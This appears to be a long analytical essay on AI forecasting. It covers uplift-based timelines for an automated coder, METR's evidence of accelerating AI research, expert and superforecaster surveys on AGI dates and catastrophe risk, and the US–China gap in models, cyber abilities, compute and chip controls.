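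The quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, and doubling no help would give no help. If *U* is today's uplift, *d* the doubling time and *A* the uplift of an automated coder, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were 2x for today's uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028. The table shows the results for other inputs. The 12-month doubling time is an invented example for a reader who thinks the AI Futures Project is far too optimistic about growth.

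| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder at | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | spring 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | late 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | autumn 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | spring 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | autumn 2028 |
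| 2x | 12 months | 20x | 51 months | late 2030 |
| 1.2x | 12 months | 20x | 79 months | early 2033 |

People have argued most about the first column. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x on average. METR's study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. He also considered a private estimate of 1.7x by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covers all the labour in AI research and so is probably lower than the figure for coding alone.

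In this model, the difference between 1.04x and 4x moves the date by only about two and a half years. Even the lowest figure gives an automated coder before the end of 2031. Raising the uplift of an automated coder from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. A date in the mid-2030s would require much slower growth, or growth that stalls.

The evidence on growth is thin and comes largely from two Anthropic staff surveys. They gave an uplift of 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and 4x for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company began using internally about five months later and surveyed staff about in April. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good compared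 with the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that growth was slower.

He accepts that staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that this won't affect the doubling time much unless the bias is growing. However, the two surveys weren't alike, since the 1.25x is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey. The starting figure is also so close to 1 that a small error in it changes the doubling time a lot. If the 4x is right but the true starting uplift was 1.5x, the unadjusted doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two, and at 1.1x it would be 1.4 months. The two surveys show that staff felt a large change, but they don't establish a growth rate that will hold for another two years.

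Uplift could also stop growing exponentially. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecasts for the first time in August, suggests that AI's judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill. An engineer who has to check everything the AI does can't become 20 times faster, however quickly it writes code. The full model doesn't include this as a separate obstacle. With Halstead's inputs, it produced a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

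### Why three similar answers count for less than three

The August forecasts used a third method, based on revenue. So far, a leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it built an automated coder. The three methods, based on uplift, time horizons and revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking and became slightly more confident, and the team moved its overall forecasts slightly earlier.

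The agreement between the three methods is some evidence for their dates, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs without working out the dates they would produce, and guesses about revenue and guesses about task length could easily have led to very different years. But the methods are not fully independent, since much of what could go wrong would affect all three.

The three estimates differ only in how they set the level of capability an automated coder requires. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same projections of compute and staff, so all three dates will be too early if investment in data centres dries up in 2027. The evidence overlaps as well. Anthropic's products improved quickly in early 2026, and that one improvement raised their time horizons, the staff's estimates of uplift and the company's revenue.

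The same few people also chose the inputs to every method, and they already had views on the answer. The AI Futures Project admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming those views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs. The test would be better if different people chose the inputs to each method without knowing one another's forecasts.

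### The November update and the feedback loop

The forecasts changed much more on November 10, 2026. METR had investigated how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research, and it estimated that Anthropic was now making AI progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, which they calculate is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, AI's effect on research had been among the areas furthest behind the scenario.

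All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

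METR's 2x measures the pace of AI progress as a whole, which depends on compute and experiments as well as coding, so it can't go straight into the table as a coding uplift. AI would probably have to speed up coding by considerably more than 1.7x to speed up overall progress by 1.7x, which suggests that Kokotajlo's 2x in August was too low, at least for Anthropic. Starting from 4x, the simple model gives autumn 2027 even with a five-month doubling time.

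In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises METR's evidence, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting acceleration, though one can still argue this from publicly released models alone. METR's staff hadn't expected this much acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. Mowshowitz thinks they should have believed the companies earlier.

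This appears to contradict Naam's figures on real research tasks at OpenAI, but the two findings concern different companies and measure different things. Naam says he uses little if any Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less detail. An AI that is still unreliable on long tasks could speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short ones. But METR's 2x depends partly on an index made of benchmarks, and Naam argues that AIs do better on benchmarks than on real work. If that gap has been widening, part of the apparent doubling in pace might not be real. Comparable records of real tasks from both companies, including failed tasks, would do more to settle this than another extrapolation.

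Even a real 2x speedup doesn't show that the loop will sustain itself. For that, each doubling of research speed must take less time than the last. In AI 2027's original model, each took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first took six months, four doublings would take about 15 months, and an unlimited number would fit into 20 months. Under the December 2025 model's median assumptions, each doubling took 20% longer than the last if better research taste alone drove progress, so four would take about 32 months. More compute and coding would shorten that, and in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster from taste alone. The AI Futures Project therefore considered a self-sustaining loop plausible but not the median case, at least before the November evidence.

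METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Zvi. That is the most relevant evidence so far, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine it. A company can also double its research speed by automating the easy half of the work and then find the other half much harder. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. That seems a sensible response to one redacted study of one company, although it still leaves a very high chance of fully automated AI research well before the end of 2031.

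### The assumption of full speed

In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts are "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", so they leave out the possibility that governments or companies deliberately slow down. Until then the team hadn't thought much about this. Its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some authors assumed they didn't. The earlier medians may therefore not be fully comparable with the later ones.

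The forecast assumes that nobody slows down, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how much time there is to act. Because of that assumption, a date of 2027 isn't evidence that a race is inevitable or that slowing down wouldn't work. The forecast also doesn't show that China would automate AI research first if American companies stopped, since it models a leading company and not a contest between two countries.

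The full-speed probability also has to be adjusted for a possible slowdown before it can be used for step 1, the actual arrival of automated research or AGI by the end of 2031. If someone gives step 1 an 85% chance at full speed and a 40% chance with a deliberate slowdown, and thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, their overall probability should be 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 63%. These numbers are invented, but the same correction applies to the real forecasts, and its size depends on political decisions that the model doesn't cover.

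## What expert panels, surveys and forecasting platforms say

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a handful of people who forecast AI for a living. Larger groups of researchers and forecasters mostly expect AGI later, in some cases by decades. They have also estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but few of those estimates have a deadline near 2031, and none of the groups were asked what would happen if the United States and China raced.

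### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date for it is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

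These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance, so the unconditional dates are later. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, which makes the overall chance by then about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The overall chance is about 40% by 2050 and doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. Multiplying medians from two questions is only approximate, but the panel's chance of AGI by the end of 2031 has to be below 20%.

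A panellist could still accept step 1 of the warning, because that step also counts AI that automates AI research, which might arrive years before AI that beats nearly every lawyer and accountant. But someone who believes in automated research by 2028 and AGI in 2050 would have to expect a very slow takeoff.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys published AI researchers, gets an earlier date. It collected the responses to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 as the year by which researchers see a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the time from survey to estimated date has shrunk from 45 years to 18.

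The same researchers gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the two answers are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts isn't sure why. Quoting only one of the dates can make the researchers seem either convinced or sceptical that such machines will come soon.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% expect it in three to five years. Together, 66% think AGI already exists or will exist by October 2031. But 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18%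 of respondents must have given both answers.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved from around 2050 at the start of 2022 to the early 2030s by 2025. The Metaculus definition includes assembling a model car from written instructions, a physical skill that the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out.

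| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Definition | Forecast | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Standing panel |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | Standing panel |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task done better and more cheaply than by people | 2042 | 1,580 published researchers in all |
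| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | Same survey |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 66% say by October 2031 | 103 researchers |

According to Portfolio, company leaders and some prominent scientists expect faster progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which gives a tentative date of mid-2028 for AI to complete months-long research projects. In spring 2026, the median panellist expected that AI would not complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until about 2030.

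### Probabilities of catastrophe

The most quoted probability of catastrophe, 10%, comes from the AI Impacts survey. Its question covers human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

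People tend to answer in round numbers, and when many of them choose 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. A doubled median therefore doesn't mean that researchers have become twice as worried. Grace (2022), who leads the survey, described an odd result from an earlier round that may have had the same cause. Different people answered two questions, and the median was 10% for extinction from humans failing to control AI but 5% for extinction from AI in general, although the narrower outcome can hardly be more likely than the broader one.

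Researchers disagree widely about the risk, and the middle half of the latest answers runs from 1% to 25%. Hanania points out this range in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He is right that an outsider can't take a precise number from the answers, but about three-quarters of respondents gave 1% or more, which shows considerable agreement that the danger deserves attention. One of his readers commented that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policies.

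The question has no deadline, so someone who expects AI to end humanity in 2150 could give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2030. News coverage often gets details like this wrong. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) applies Hubinger's estimate to "this decade". The article itself correctly says within the next decade, so the summary puts his deadline about six years too early.

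The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert's estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

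The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is true for the two later dates, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The outcome also differs from the one in the warning, because it includes a pandemic that killed a billion people, even if civilisation recovered, but excludes a permanent AI takeover that killed nobody.

In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it a 0.38% chance.

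*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030 and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm. The study defines catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so its estimates are not directly comparable with the panel's 1%. The hijacked network of computers that Amodei fears could meet this threshold without killing anyone. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the estimates also assume that nobody introduces further safeguards.

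The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the panel thought there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035, and gave a 25% chance by 2031. If the 2031 figure also assumes that the event happens, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16%, and the two groups of experts may disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers.

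In Cybernews's poll, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. The question closely resembles the warning, but a person who thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster might reasonably call that a plausible major risk. On a question about numerical probability, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, though over the whole century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

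The highest figures come from individuals. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both estimates appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

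| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Outcome and deadline | Probability | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18% | 1,489 researchers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid | Median expert on the panel |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Published 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks | 272 experts |
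| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI, by 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | Medians of each group |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction, within a decade | Over 10% | One person |
| Hinton | Reported 2026 | Extinction, potentially within a decade | 10% | One person |
| Irving | Reported 2026 | Extinction, no deadline | About 50% | One person |
| Williams | September 2026 | Extinction, within three years | 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | One person |

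### No forecast for a race

None of these probabilities is conditional on a race between the United States and China. Williams's comes closest, because AI companies without regulation or a coordinated slowdown would probably be racing, but they could be racing each other rather than companies in the other country. The experts in the Delphi study ranked the AI race among the five greatest threats, according to NDTV. That ranking supports the idea that racing is dangerous, but it doesn't give a probability that a race would end in catastrophe.

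The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast is conditional on rapid progress, with or without a race. Its median of 1% still limits how much risk a panellist who accepts it can consistently assign to a close race. If half of all futures with rapid progress included a close race, and every catastrophe happened in that half, the chance of catastrophe given a close race would be 2%. If only a fifth included one, the chance could be as high as 5%.

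In the worked example that multiplies the four steps, the invented middling reader gave about a 10% chance that the remaining steps would all follow if AGI arrived, and the doubtful one gave 1.5%. The median expert's 1% is lower than both, although it covers catastrophes with and without a race. Part of the difference arises because the panel's question has an earlier deadline and excludes a takeover that leaves most people alive. Even so, someone who gives the warning a substantial probability disagrees with this panel about how dangerous advanced AI is, as well as about when it will arrive.

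### Who answers, and what they assume

Some of the variation comes from who takes part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. The question was adapted from a 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the median was 5%. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also mentions that its question specified "unimpeded" AI development and that AI had progressed for two years between the surveys.

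Public statements by AI company staff have a similar bias. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Irving. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives extinction at least a 10% chance and calls that absurdly high. But Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that it acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. People who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to give such an interview.

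AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by inviting everyone who published at six leading venues in a given year. It sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an earlier invitation because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results would be too high. But researchers at the leading companies, some of whom are among the most worried, are probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace attributes the survey's poor reputation with some critics to misunderstandings. The sample is much broader than a dozen interviews, but with a 10% response rate nobody can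 tell how far off the results are, or in which direction.

Experts differ widely even within the same small sample, which low response rates don't explain. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put it at 60–80%, while others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A third group thought too little is known to give a number. A median usually leaves out people who don't give a number, which makes the field look more confident than it is.

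Forecasters also make different assumptions about how people will respond. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect a smaller disaster to bring in protective rules before anything kills 10% of humanity. The median panellist gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Williams bases his 70% estimate on the assumption that no such rules arrive. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore hold both a high estimate like his and a low overall estimate. It would then be a mistake to cite the low estimate as a reason for governments to do nothing, because it depends on their intervention.

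### The panels' record

Panels have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

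Experts were similarly cautious when the institute asked about METR's time horizons in 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase experts expected over eight months. This was partly unlucky timing, since Anthropic had been using the model internally before the survey opened.

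The longer forecast is harder to justify. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-term trend. But the median expert expected 8 hours only by about 2030, which is 1.2 further doublings in three or four years. Growth would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half years or more. From the Mythos result, even the old seven-month trend reaches 8 hours in early 2027. A slowdown is possible, but it would have to begin almost immediately.

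AI Impacts' dates may also be biased late. If forecasters have already allowed for everything they expect to learn, their dates should be about as likely to move later as earlier. But the median date for machines doing every task has moved earlier in every new survey since 2016. Three shifts aren't conclusive, since the respondents changed between surveys, but they are a reason to think 2042 is too late, especially since the responses are from 2024.

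Better forecasts of progress would make step 1 more likely, but not necessarily step 4. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered separately for slow and rapid progress. A panellist who had badly underestimated AI could move entirely to the rapid case, and the chance of catastrophe by 2030 would still be only 1%. Anyone arguing for 10% has to dispute the panel's view of what very capable AI would do, and knowing when a model will finish an eight-hour coding task is little help with that.

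*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI specifically, so it is difficult to know how far to trust their confidence. They have no track record of predicting AI-caused extinction either. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that claims about extinction lack the falsifiability that science requires. A forecast with a definition and a date is less open to this objection, since people can check it when the date arrives, but a single check would reveal very little. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gave catastrophe a 1% chance will have assigned 99% to what happened, and one who gave it a 10% chance will have assigned 90%. That favours the first forecaster by only 1.1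 to 1.

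## How far China is behind the United States, and whether it is racing

Step 2 of the warning depends on how close the two countries will be when AGI arrives, but none of these panels estimated that. The current gap is easier to measure, and most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, though the figure varies with the test. A small gap doesn't by itself show that China is racing.

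### The lag in months

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and by between 4 and 14 months. The lag is the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out on December 1, 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 144.9, had come out in April, about seven and a half months earlier.

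The lag of any single model is quite uncertain. With the margin of error, Epoch AI's score for DeepSeek-V3.2 ranges from 141.0 to 147.2. An American model had reached the lower score by January 2025 and another reached the higher one that July, so the lag could be from about five months to ten or more.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private. The eight-month gap was also a large difference in ability. CAISI estimates a single ability score for each model from the tasks it solves and how hard they are. By those scores, if DeepSeek V4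 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the comparison, should solve it about 93% of the time.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3% in October. These figures measure differences in performance, which depend heavily on how hard the tests are. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 97%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 78% and 44%. Once the leader is near full marks, the percentage gap has to shrink, even if the follower is no closer on harder work.

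By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the lag could grow to nine months.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, according to the AI Futures Project's dates. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after finishing them than American companies do, the real lag is longer than the published one.

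### Cyber abilities

Average scores can hide differences in the abilities most relevant to catastrophe, such as hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for these abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier American ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

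AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why, since it found a lag of about four months on cyber tasks but six months overall.

| Source | Chinese model | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average |
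| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | General | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.2 had caught up with American models from before a large jump in cyber ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest gains AISI has seen. A Chinese model would have to match them by about November to keep the lag within seven months, and in July the newest one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was not close. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network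 attack in one of ten attempts, so it is already dangerous to small, poorly defended organisations.

### The gap in compute

The United States is much further ahead in compute than in models, though nobody knows exactly how far. The AI Futures Project estimates that China has 12% of the world's AI compute, but says this figure is uncertain. The United States would then have at most 88%, or about seven times China's share. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 times, which would leave China with less than 6% of the world total. The two estimates conflict, but they may be counting differently, since Chinese companies also use American chips in other countries.

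Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This compares only the two companies' annual production, so it leaves out the chips China already has, its other chipmakers, and the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for stricter controls, so it has reasons to prefer striking numbers, but Chinese executives also say the shortage of chips is one of their main constraints.

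In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to Epoch's index, so a sevenfold or even sixteenfold advantage in compute doesn't make models seven or sixteen times better. A country with a tenth of the compute would be a fixed number of points behind, and better algorithms could make up some of them.

### Chips and copied answers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the rules spread to more chips, tools and Chinese companies. In April 2025 the United States extended them to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In December 2025, however, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The more chips China receives through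 licensed sales, the more the compute gap narrows, but the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia does not count these chips.

Chinese companies also get American chips without a licence. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance instead rent chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their flagship models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. They could do this because US law controlled the sale of chips but not their remote use.

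A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for access to large amounts of this overseas compute. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. A model that is six months behind when released is a year behind when its successor arrives six months later. With a year between releases, it would be 18 months behind when replaced. Other Chinese companies could release something better in the meantime, unless the rule delays them too.

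Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, narrows the gap without extra chips. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. Moonshot has credited the model's performance to original design changes.

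The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of hacking. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber training.

American companies' safeguards against distillation seem to be partly working. One of The Business Times' sources blames them for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November and may now not finish until 2027.

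China also benefits from following in ordinary ways, such as reading research and copying methods that American companies have shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind without drafting, instead of 6–7. The estimate is rough because nobody can observe how China would progress without following. If it is about right, China's current pace is a poor guide to how fast it would progress if it were leading. Anthropic thinks the American lead could reach 12–24 months if the government closed off both distillation and illicit access to chips.

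Critics of the controls expect them to backfire by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry. The Cairo Review points to Huawei's work on a domestic supply chain, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. The shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to make their models more efficient. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, released in November, matches models about three to four times its size. But the reported delays suggest that, for now, the controls hurt Chinese companies more than the pressure to be efficient helps them.

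### Whether Beijing wants to get there first

Even if China is close behind the United States, it may not be racing to build AGI first. The Chinese government may want the benefits of AI without expecting a decisive prize for whoever gets there first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on getting industries to use AI, to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 does mention AGI, but only to state that China will "explore development paths" for it.

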